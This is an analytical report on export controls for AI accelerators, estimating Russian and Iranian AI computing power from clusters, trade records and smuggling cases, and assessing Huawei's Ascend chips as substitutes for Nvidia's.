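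The public evidence on export controls in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan is firm only for exports to Russia. All three belong to the sanctions coalition as defined in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), written for the KSE Institute in Kyiv. Japan also shares a list of 50 "common high priority" goods with the United States, the EU and Britain. The list sorts goods by type, with integrated circuits in the top tier, and has no measure of chip speed. This suits an embargo meant to keep even washing-machine chips out of Russian missiles, but it is no use for deciding which accelerators may go to Abu Dhabi.

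Japan puts Wassenaar entries into its Export Trade Control Order, as the compliance company TIMEWELL explains, and can add its own. Taiwan has modelled its dual-use list on the EU's, but an EU entry has no force there until Taiwan adopts it. An analyst should find a performance threshold in the national list in force on the shipping date before assuming that Japan, Taiwan or the EU applies it to exports to the Gulf.

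| Jurisdiction | Performance control on AI chips | Russia | Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips | Presumption of denial | Licence for D:4 states; approved Emirati entities exempt |
| European Union | TPP of 6,000, since 15 November 2025 | Ban on dual-use goods and many other electronics | Licence from a member state |
| United Kingdom | Same entry as the EU, since 16 December 2025 | Ban on dual-use goods and many other electronics | British licence |
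| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Check the current national list | Restrictions on listed goods, including electronics | Depends on the national list |

Sanctions on Russia differ from general control lists because they also name buyers. On 23 July 2026 the EU adopted its 21st package, with 218 new listings (The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up Russian sanctions as largest listings package targets crypto, banks*). It also extended its limits on dual-use exports to 51 more organisations, including companies in China, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and the UAE (24.hu's *Elfogadta az EU az Oroszország elleni 21. szankciós csomagot* (2026)). A European dealer must therefore check buyers' names even in countries that are not under embargo. However, the EU listing does not stop a listed Turkish company from buying the same chip from a dealer in Shenzhen.

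### The customs union and the states without sanctions

Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia form the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union. A server from Taiwan goes through customs once, when it enters the union. If an importer in Almaty clears it and pays the duty, it can travel by truck to Moscow much as goods travel from Spain to France. There is no ordinary export declaration at the Russian border, so there is no document on which an officer would expect to see a licence.

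The coalition treats Belarus much like Russia, but it can't do the same to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia without cutting off their ordinary trade. These three governments can watch for sensitive re-exports, and have reason to because their banks and companies fear US penalties. But systematic checks on goods going to Russia would defeat much of the purpose of the Eurasian Economic Union, of which Russia is by far the largest member. The last dependable inspection of a server containing AI chips is therefore the one before it enters Kazakhstan.

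India, Turkey and China ship goods to Russia by land, sea or air. Each has its own export-control law, but none applies Western sanctions as domestic law. An Indian trader who sends an H100 to Moscow breaks US law, but Indian customs needs an Indian rule to seize the chip. India and Turkey are Wassenaar members, so they may have such a rule in the older computer entry. An H100 server can meet that entry's threshold, but a B300 server would fall below it.

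Iran's position is slightly worse than Russia's here. Russia can veto UN Security Council sanctions against itself, whereas the UN reimposed its arms embargo on Iran in 2025, as SIPRI notes. UN measures also formally bind India, Turkey and China, although Russia and China dispute that the embargo is back in force. An accelerator for a civilian data centre isn't obviously a weapon, so the embargo gives customs services a reason to inspect such a shipment closely but doesn't clearly ban it.

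### The UAE's own law and Pax Silica

The UAE passed an export-control law in 2007 and replaced it in 2021. Its Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation issues permits for the export, re-export and transit of listed goods, and oversees how UN sanctions are applied. The Emirati authorities therefore have legal tools to stop a shipment in Dubai, but the UAE has not adopted the American or European sanctions on Russia. National control lists also usually draw on those of the international regimes, and because the Wassenaar list has no entry for AI chips, the Emirati list probably omits them too. BIS eased American licensing for the UAE when it moved the country to Country Group A:5 in July 2026, but this could not add chips to the Emirati list.

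Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI, might help close such gaps. It held its first summit in Washington in December 2025. Israel was among the first signatories, Qatar signed on 12 January 2026 and the UAE followed days later (The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026)). Saudi Arabia had only held initial talks by then, and Taiwan had attended the first summit as a guest (Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*).

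Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives the group 35 members at its second summit, in June 2026, but this appears to be the number of countries that signed a joint statement on AI, which is how the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* describes it. Bahrain signed the statement without having been formally admitted to the group (MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact*). The Middle Eastern members as of June 2026 were therefore Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

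Membership is weak evidence of a state's export controls, because the declaration is a political commitment with no common list of goods and no duty to refuse a licence. India, which the Emirati ministry counts as a member, still trades freely with Russia.

### Whether US law makes the mismatch harmless

There is a serious argument that these differences hardly matter. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law covers nearly every leading accelerator wherever it goes, so an A100 that falls below the EU threshold still needs a US licence to be shipped to Almaty. The companies with the most to lose, including TSMC, Nvidia and the large server makers, can't operate without American technology, so they will obey. On this view, other governments' control lists help, but one strict US rule is enough.

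American pressure has changed behaviour abroad. In July 2024 the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks about payments for sensitive goods bound for Russia. Risinger and colleagues find that Indian exports in one tier of the priority list, which includes electronic components and cameras, reached $137 million that August and fell to $7 million in September. They attribute the drop mainly to the threat of sanctions, and partly to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade. In *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, Feldstein and Brauer (2024) also describe how US officials pushed G42 to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers.

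But banks and G42 had a great deal to lose, unlike a trading company set up last month in Bishkek. US law works against such a company only if someone physically stops the goods. BIS has no power to inspect shipments in Kyrgyzstan, so it has to persuade the local customs service to do so, often for a breach of a foreign law that the local government never agreed to. BIS was also badly equipped to identify the right shipments in 2024, when, Feldstein and Brauer report, its analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Excel spreadsheets to track violators.

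The EU also depends on foreign help, and its law has less reach. It has no foreign direct product rule, so its law covers a resale in Dubai only if there is some link to the EU, such as a European company taking part. The EU requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts. This helps deter distributors that want to keep their supplier, but it does not deter shell companies.

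Matching control lists would therefore be useful even though US law already covers the chips. If Turkey or the UAE controlled H100s under its own law, its officers could hold a suspicious consignment without waiting for an American request, and its prosecutors could charge the trader at home. These national controls would also matter if the US became less committed to its own. SIPRI finds that Western coordination of arms embargoes on Russia weakened during 2025 because US policy changed, and chip controls that rest on US rules alone could likewise weaken after a US election.

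Even a willing customs service needs records that others can check, but two of the most important transit states provide very few. The UAE reports no product-level trade statistics to the UN, and as of early 2026 Kazakhstan's latest detailed figures were from February 2024, according to Risinger and colleagues. An investigator can see servers leaving Taiwan or Germany for either country but has no matching export figures to show how many went on to Russia.

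## Estimating how much AI computing power Russia and Iran have

Russia and Iran disclose little about their AI accelerators, so an outside estimate has to combine records of purchases made before the 2022 embargo, trade data, owners' descriptions of their clusters, and statements by officials and companies. The same chip can appear in several of these sources. For example, a server that reached Moscow in 2024 may appear in a university's announcement two years later, and adding the two records together would count it twice. The safest approach is to start with the known clusters, because their owners usually say which chips they contain, and then add only imports that can't already be in those clusters.

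### Clusters from before the embargo

Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine, built three supercomputers in 2021 to train neural networks. OpenNET's *Опубликована 67 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* lists 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips in Chervonenkis, 1,088 in Galushkin and 1,096 in Lyapunov. OpenNET draws on the June 2026 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Chervonenkis figure matches Yandex's *Supercomputers*, and the Lyapunov figure matches ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021). These matches only weakly confirm the counts, since all the figures probably come from Yandex.

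The three machines have 3,776 A100s in total. An A100 is 0.315 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so they come to about 1,190 H100-equivalents.

Sberbank, the state-owned bank that leads much of Russia's AI work, has two older clusters, Christofari (2019) and Christofari Neo (2021). Their Top500 entries don't list the number of GPUs, but it can be calculated from the "cores" column. For machines like these, the column counts both CPU cores and the GPUs' "streaming multiprocessors", the blocks of circuits that share the work. Christofari Neo consists of Nvidia's DGX A100 servers, each with two 64-core CPUs and eight A100s with 108 blocks apiece, for a total of 992 "cores" per server. The entry lists 98,208 cores, which is exactly 99 servers, so the cluster has 792 A100s. The same calculation for Christofari gives 75 servers with 1,200 V100s in total, an older chip with about an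 eighth of the H100's speed. Together, the two clusters come to about 400 H100-equivalents.

The five machines therefore add up to about 1,600 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 200 modern servers. Chervonenkis, with the same chips throughout, fell from 19th fastest machine on the list in November 2021 to 101st by June 2026.

The TOP500 list leaves out a lot of computing power. Owners enter their machines voluntarily, and a company with smuggled H100s has good reason not to. The list ranks machines by a test of 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models hardly use. It also has a minimum speed, 2.857 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Smaller clusters and GPUs scattered through commercial cloud data centres don't appear.

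Purchase records from before 2022, by contrast, overstate computing power because they include hardware that has since failed or left the country. They can also mislead about ownership. Nebius Group, which Yandex's founder Arkady Volozh set up, has a contract worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. But Kiselev (2026) points out in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that Nebius has its headquarters in the Netherlands. Counting it as Russian because of its origins would greatly inflate the total.

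### Official claims and the Moscow State University machine

Statements by officials are the least reliable of the four records, partly because they use vague units. Moscow State University announced that its MSU-270 supercomputer was the "second or third most powerful" in the world, according to *Computer science* by T-invariant, an independent Russian outlet. T-invariant also reports that the university bought parts for it through a Chinese firm that trades on the shopping site AliExpress. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Builds Nvidia-Powered MSU-270 Supercomputer Restricted to Elite Circle* repeats T-invariant's finding that even senior researchers at the university can't use the machine.

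Shilov's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* reports a speed of 400 "AI petaflops" for what appears to be the same machine. If that means dense 16-bit arithmetic, MSU-270 equals about 400 H100s. Manufacturers often quote speeds for sparse data, which would halve the figure to 200, and sparse 8-bit arithmetic would halve it again. The machine is therefore equivalent to between 100 and 400 H100s, and even the top of that range is far from second or third in the world. The machine shows that well-connected Russian buyers could get Nvidia hardware, or at least the parts for a working cluster, after the embargo began.

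Planned supercomputers should be counted separately from working ones. HSE University in Moscow, for example, plans to open its second supercomputer, mainly for AI, by the end of 2026. It will add no computing power until it runs, and its chips may already be in the country and counted in the import figures.

### The servers from Mumbai

The best evidence of large imports since 2022 is a Bloomberg News investigation, republished by The Edge Malaysia (2024). Bloomberg used shipping records from two commercial trade-data firms, ImportGenius and NBD. It found that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024, for about US$300 million. The servers were PowerEdge XE9680s, which hold eight accelerators each. Dell sells this model with either Nvidia or AMD chips. The records specify the chips for 998 of the servers,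 all of which had Nvidia H100s.

The figures are reasonably consistent. The 1,111 servers had an average price of US$260,000, which is plausible for a server full of H100s and gives a total of US$289 million. Documents for at least 834 of the servers list Malaysia as the country of origin. Indian import records show that 1,407 servers of the same model arrived from Malaysia between March and August 2024, more than enough to supply the Russian orders. Those records list a Dell subsidiary in India as the importer and another in Singapore as the supplier.

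Shreya was an unusual seller of AI servers, but it had ties to Russia. Its founder started the business in Moscow in 1995, and it owed most of its debt to Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned state bank that finances the Russian arms industry. It began shipping computer hardware in September 2022, with a US$755,333 consignment. The two Russian buyers of the Dell servers were trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, and Main Chain had existed only since January 2023. A second Indian company at Shreya's address, Hayers Infotech, also supplied Main Chain. The two Indian firms had exported US$434 million of high-tech goods to Russia since February 2022.

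Shreya did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Dell said it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and acted against resellers that broke the rules. Nvidia and AMD also said they insisted on compliance. In the statements Bloomberg printed, none of the three disputed the shipments. A senior Indian official said India's exports complied with Indian law, which is probably right, because India does not apply the Western sanctions. People familiar with the Indian government's position said Shreya was not among the companies Washington had complained about.

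On 30 October 2024, two days after Bloomberg's report, the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya and Main Chain (which it spells "Mein Chein"). *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) confirms that Shreya had sent Russia advanced servers for AI, but values its shipments of US technology since 2023 at "tens of millions of dollars", well below Bloomberg's US$300 million for five months. Even US$99 million, the top of that range, would pay for only 380 servers at US$260,000 each. The Treasury may have counted only the shipments it could document to its own standard, or its data may have ended before the summer. Bloomberg's figure deserves more weight because it is more detailed and easier to check, but a careful estimate has to allow for the lower one. Shreya was still under US sanctions on 30 December 2025, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the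 Treasury's public database.

Even accurate trade records like these don't show who uses the servers, because they list the importer and Main Chain was a wholesaler. The customs code, 847150, also covers ordinary computers, so investigators could identify the H100s only because someone had written the model and specifications on the paperwork. Shipments are much harder to find when smugglers leave out those details or declare the goods under another code.

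### What 8,900 chips could do

With eight chips in each of the 1,111 servers, the consignment comes to 8,888 H100s. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, the formula for training compute gives:

8,888 chips × 989 × 10^12 operations a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so this single trade route could in principle have supplied enough chips to repeat that training in about 66 days. This assumes that every server held H100s and arrived in working order, and that one owner linked them all into a single cluster. The table shows how the total changes when those assumptions fail, with utilisation still at 40%.

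| Assumption | H100s in one cluster | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,111 servers hold H100s and work together | 8,888 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Only the 998 servers with known chips count | 7,984 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| The trade was worth US$99 million | about 3,000 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| Ten buyers took equal shares of the 1,111 | about 890 each | 0.27 × 10^25 each |

The assumption about linking the servers is the weakest. The fast connections inside a Dell server join only its own eight chips. Joining a thousand servers takes thousands of high-speed network cards, many switches and a building with enough power and cooling for all of them. Two trading companies bought the servers in batches over five months, which looks more like stock for resale to several customers than one large project. With a tenth of the chips, a buyer would need about 22 months to match the computation used to train GPT-4.

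The performance of Russian models also gives no sign of a large pooled cluster. Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* reports that in December 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models. But models can be weak for other reasons, and the owners may be using the chips to run models rather than train them. For an army or a bank, 890 H100s are still a considerable source of computing power.

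### Imports and drone strikes in 2026

Russia's imports of GPU servers appear to have fallen sharply by late 2026. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that the number arriving by parallel import (import without the maker's consent) fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six. CNews credits these figures to Kodik, which CNews' company directory links to a Russian AI firm. A firm in this market may see only part of the trade or have a commercial reason to stress the shortage. "GPU servers" can also include machines with one or two modest cards. Until someone can compare the figures with customs records, they are useful only for orders of magnitude.

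The 2024 figure is consistent with the Mumbai case, in which one exporter sent more than a thousand servers in five months. It is less consistent with Bryanski's Reuters report of 26 November, *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, which says that sanctions have halted Russia's imports of the American chips needed to train AI models and that the country built its training supercomputers before the war. This is true of the five machines in the TOP500, but as a description of the whole period since 2022 it conflicts with the Indian shipping records and the Moscow State University machine. The claim that imports have halted is more accurate for 2026 than for 2024.

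Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the best Chinese chips, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

Russia may also have lost some of its chips. Between 8 and 18 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres, a Sberbank data centre and one that serves the social network VKontakte, according to Cotidianul's *Yandex, „Google-ul Rusiei”, lovită de trei ori în patru zile*. The Yandex sites included Sasovo, which housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir, which housed a third, Galushkin. All three supercomputers may have gone out of service, according to T-invariant's reporting in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Observers quoted by the Associated Press thought the fires had probably damaged high-performance chips.

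Yandex, however, says that the machines survived and that it is installing them at new sites, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). It gave no date for a restart. Yandex has an interest in reassuring customers, and satellite pictures of a burnt roof can't show what happened to the racks below it. But the two accounts are partly compatible, because a supercomputer in crates is intact but out of service. An analyst can therefore count the 1,190 H100-equivalents in Russia's stock but exclude them from the computing power Russia could use that autumn.

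The Sberbank strike's effect on chip numbers is harder to estimate. Главком's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report, describes the bank's site as still under construction, so it may have held few accelerators. Sberbank's two known clusters are at Skolkovo, near Moscow, which T-invariant considers relatively well protected.

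### Electricity, credit and engineers

At Sberbank's AI Journey conference on 26 November, Vladimir Putin named electricity, power grids and complex components as bottlenecks in the technological race. He also said that Russia was betting on its own "sovereign" models and must avoid a situation in which "someone presses a button for us, and everything stops working altogether", according to Mint's *Russia’s AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions*.

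Electricity limits future growth much more than the present stock. SITA's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt* puts the capacity of Russian data centres of all kinds at about 1.8 gigawatts, against 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. The 8,888 H100s from the Mumbai case would draw up to 6.2 megawatts, or perhaps 12 with the rest of the servers and cooling, which is less than 1% of the Russian total. A million H100s would use nearly two-fifths of that total for the chips alone. SITA also reports that the Yandex and Sberbank sites hit in October accounted for about 11% of national capacity.

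*Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (Associated Press, in Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that most experts expect repairs to take months or even years. Putin has approved a programme to build data centres far from the front, in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, and Главком reports that planners are considering sheltering them in old mines and quarries. Putin has also signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad with the security services' permission.

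High interest rates make chips a poor investment in Russia. The Bank of Russia's key rate was 21% from October 2024 to June 2025. At that rate, a company that borrowed the price of the 1,111 Dell servers would owe about US$61 million in interest in the first year, while newer chips made the servers less competitive. Private investors provide little funding. Russian AI companies raised only about US$30 million in venture capital in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times, while OpenAI alone raised more than US$6 billion. The Russian technology investor Stepan Gershuni told the New York Times that a serious rival to the leading models could cost billions or tens of billions of dollars.

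Emigration affects what Russia can do with its chips. Keeping thousands of accelerators busy takes engineers who can split a model across them, find failing parts and restart a run, and many of Russia's specialists left after the invasion. If their absence cut utilisation from 40% to 25%, the Mumbai servers would perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days instead of 2.7 × 10^25. Kiselev thinks the deeper problem is weak property rights and courts, which discourage private companies from investing at all. That argument explains slow growth better than it explains the present stock of chips, since state-owned Sberbank can buy them on government orders.

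### Iran

All four kinds of record are weaker for Iran. The country had been under a broad American embargo for decades before AI accelerators existed, so Iranian companies could never order them openly, as Russia's Yandex could order A100s before 2022. Trade data are unreliable because much of Iran's electronics trade goes through middlemen in the United Arab Emirates, so the exporting country may record Dubai as the destination for a server that ends up in Tehran.

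The best-known Iranian supercomputer is Simorgh, which officials unveiled at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran in 2021. They gave its speed as 0.56 petaflops and promised to raise it to one petaflop. Simorgh is a general scientific machine, and its stated speed is presumably for 64-bit arithmetic. Two servers with eight H100s each can roughly match it at that precision. Even at one petaflop, Simorgh would be well below the minimum for the TOP500 list, so analysts can learn almost nothing about Iran's computing power from the list.

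In 2021 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called for the country to become one of the ten leading countries in AI, and in March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform. The prototype could run on a few servers, so it isn't evidence that Iran has a large cluster. Iran probably also has many consumer graphics cards, which are easier to smuggle than 100-kilogram servers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has about a third of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). A thousand of them would count as more than 300 H100-equivalents, but they lack the fast links needed to train a large model together.

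Iran also has fewer private companies that might buy accelerators in large numbers. Kiselev describes a boom in the 2010s, when sanctions sheltered local versions of Amazon and Uber, but says it ended after members of the elite seized the businesses.

Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel makes any earlier inventory of its chips less reliable. Strikes can destroy servers or cut off their electricity, and owners can move them beforehand, so a list of bombed buildings doesn't show how many chips were lost. Without records of which machines were in which buildings, widening the estimate's range is safer than subtracting a number for war damage. More damage was possible in late 2026, because the American and Israeli militaries had drawn up plans for renewed strikes, according to a New York Times report cited by Hürriyet Daily News.

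### A range for each state

The table adds up the Russian stock in H100-equivalents as of late November 2026. It includes Yandex's three machines even though they were out of service.

| Part of the stock | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Yandex and Sberbank clusters | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Moscow State University's MSU-270 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Other hardware bought before 2022 | 300 | 800 | 2,000 |
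| Servers from the Mumbai case | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8,900 |
| Other imports since 2022 | 0 | 2,000 | 17,000 |
| **Total** | **3,000** | **12,600** | **29,900** |

The figures for other hardware bought before 2022 are guesses, based on the assumption that the known clusters made up between 44% and 84% of what Russia owned before the embargo. The low estimate for the Mumbai servers assumes about US$33 million, based on the Treasury's "tens of millions". The middle estimate counts only servers with confirmed H100s.

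The middle figure for other imports starts from the US$134 million of high-tech goods that Shreya and Hayers Infotech sold to Russia on top of the Dell servers. If half of that money paid for AI servers at the same price as the Dell servers, it bought about 2,000 chips. The high figure is based on 3,000 servers in 2024, an interpretation of Kodik's "thousands", each with eight H100s. It excludes the Mumbai servers and includes 2,000 chips for other years. "Thousands" could mean more than 3,000, but many GPU servers have fewer or weaker chips, so 30,000 is a reasonable ceiling.

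The estimate of Russia's total AI computing power therefore depends mostly on whether the Indian shipping records are accurate. Yandex's three machines account for 40% of the total in the low estimate and less than a tenth in the middle one. If the low estimate is right, the October strikes were a national setback.

Iran plausibly has between 100 and 3,000 H100-equivalents, though neither figure is based on a count. The lower figure equals about a dozen H100 servers, or 300 gaming cards, which universities and cloud companies in a country of some 90 million people could easily have collected. The upper figure equals about 375 servers, which would cost nearly US$100 million at the Mumbai price. Smuggling that many is possible, but the operation would have to be about a third as large as the Indian one and leave less evidence. A reliable estimate would require shipping records like Bloomberg's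 or an inventory of Iranian data centres.

ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's figures for November, which put the two largest American sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, apparently combined, or an average of roughly 1.06 million each. Russia's whole stock is between 0.3% and 2.8% of that average, with a middle estimate of 1.2%, and Iran's is between 0.01% and 0.3%. The other 94 sites that Epoch tracks average about 146,000 H100-equivalents, and Russia's middle estimate is about 9% of that.

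## Judging whether Chinese or Russian chips could replace Nvidia's

By late 2026, apparently few smuggled Nvidia servers were still reaching Russia, and its alternatives were to buy Chinese accelerators or make its own. The Gulf states could also turn to China if they came to dislike the terms of their American licences.

A substitute for Nvidia's chips must do calculations and read data from memory fast enough, exchange results with thousands of other chips, and run the software that customers already use. Its maker must also produce enough chips and be willing to supply a sanctioned buyer. Buyers can make up for slower chips by installing more of them, which requires extra electricity and engineering, but only if they can obtain enough chips.

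### Speed and memory

The most plausible substitute is the Ascend 950, the 2026 generation of accelerators from the Chinese company Huawei. Its two versions use the same processor. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory, while the 950DT has high-bandwidth memory and was due in the last quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI puts the 950DT at about half the H100's arithmetic speed, so Huawei's best chip trails Nvidia's by about four years. The 950PR also seems to have launched with less performance than planned. The specifications in CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип, он втрое быстрее* (2026) put the Atlas 350, the first card built around the 950PR, about a fifth below the planned speed. The table converts these figures into total processing performance (TPP).

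| Chip | TPP | Share of an H100 | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, as planned | 8,000 | 0.51 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | 6,240 | 0.39 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 0.51 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

Huawei says the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia designed for China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) points out that nobody can verify this, because the claim concerns 4-bit arithmetic and Nvidia chips of the H20's generation have no 4-bit circuits. The same article places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200 in performance, but memory capacity is the only specification in the table that supports this ranking. The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same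 speed, and both read memory more than twice as fast as the 950PR.

Slow memory matters most when a model generates its answer, because the chip has to read all the weights again for each new token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. An Atlas 350 can read that 40 times a second, which limits it to about 40 tokens a second for a single user, compared with about 95 for an H100. Slow memory matters less when the model processes the user's question, because the chip can handle many tokens each time it loads the weights. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage because it couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei describes the chip's memory as its own high-bandwidth type, but Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph of the chip that the memory is closer to the kind used in phones and laptops.

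Epoch AI's comparison is independent of Huawei's marketing, but it relies on Huawei's specifications rather than laboratory measurements. The hands-on evidence comes from customers, including several in Russia, and mostly concerns earlier or unnamed chips.

### Links and software

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 older Ascend 910C chips, each of which can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others. Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second. Tom's Hardware puts the CloudMatrix's speed at about 300 petaflops, which equals roughly 300 H100s if the figure is for dense 16-bit arithmetic. The site also reports that the CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. The extra power use matters less in Siberia, where electricity is cheap, than in Moscow, where data centres struggle to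 get grid connections.

The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD can join 8,192 chips. Huawei gives a link speed of 1 terabyte a second per chip, but Epoch AI explains that this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the shared network. Data for a distant chip has to pass through several switches and may be delayed by other traffic. Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to calculate the loss of speed. At its annual conference in September 2026, the company said that systems built with the 950 had entered "large-scale commercial use", according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Commercial use is little evidence of how well the systems train large models.

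Most AI programs use CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature, and engineers often have to rewrite code to get good performance from it. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when it couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The software has improved since then. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend chips, and by late November it was reportedly training its next flagship on them, according to Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*. Success would be better evidence than any specification that Ascend can replace Nvidia for large models. A Russian bank would still find the change harder than DeepSeek did, because it has fewer specialists and could expect less help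 from Huawei's engineers.

### Production and the queue

Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026. That figure excludes the 950DT and the older 910C, which is why Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascend chips is twice as high, at 1.5 million. Epoch AI converts this total into 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia.

The processors come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines because export controls keep them out of China. It makes the 950PR on a 7-nanometre-class process by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and causes more defects. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that a finished Ascend takes about eight months to make, while TSMC needs about three months for similar processes. An order started in May 2026 would therefore have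 produced its first chips around the end of the year.

Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories made enough high-bandwidth memory for only 240,000 of the 2026 chips. Another 430,000 were 910Cs with foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled, and that stockpile was due to run out during the year. Huawei was therefore running out of memory for the 910C, which has a larger processor than the 950 and does more arithmetic. Epoch AI's total implies that each 910C counts for about 0.8 of an H100, compared with 0.5 for the 950.

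Chinese companies want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make. ByteDance ordered US$5.6 billion of the 950PR, nearly half of the US$12 billion that Huawei expected from all its AI chips in 2026. Alibaba and Tencent also placed large orders, and the 950PR's price reportedly rose by about 20%. In September, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters to early 2027, but an earlier launch does not increase its supply of memory or SMIC's manufacturing capacity.

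### What Russian buyers have done

The Russian banks Sberbank and T-Bank tested Chinese accelerators in September 2025 and found that they were cheaper than Nvidia's but overheated and were less stable, according to CNews. One Russian specialist thought they could handle fraud detection and voice assistants but not the further training of large language models. That December the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology announced that some non-Nvidia cards matched or beat Nvidia's A100 in certain kinds of calculation (Rambler's *Ученые МФТИ нашли альтернативу графическим процессорам Nvidia*). The A100 dates from 2020 and is less than a third as fast as the H100. The institute used the results to launch a centre that advises companies on buying such cards, so it had an interest in favourable results.

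VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, has gone beyond testing Chinese GPUs. It installed its first in March 2026 and plans to replace its Nvidia chips gradually. On 8 April, the bank reported stable performance and high compatibility with its existing systems, but it didn't disclose the supplier, the number of chips or the price (Rambler's *ВТБ уходит от чипов Nvidia к их конкурентам из Китая*). The cluster could contain a few dozen chips or a few thousand, so estimates of Russia's computing power can't include it until someone publishes a count. VTB's deputy chief executive, Vadim Kulik, acknowledged that it was difficult to find, test and import Chinese technology on an industrial scale.

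Sberbank had still not announced a comparable purchase when its chief executive, German Gref, accompanied Vladimir Putin to Beijing in May. Gref said he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, the bank's main AI model, but did not say which ones (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*). In August, *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (Vedomosti, 2026) reported that ready-made systems with Chinese GPUs could go on sale in Russia in 2027, but that companies in the market did not expect them to replace Nvidia on a large scale.

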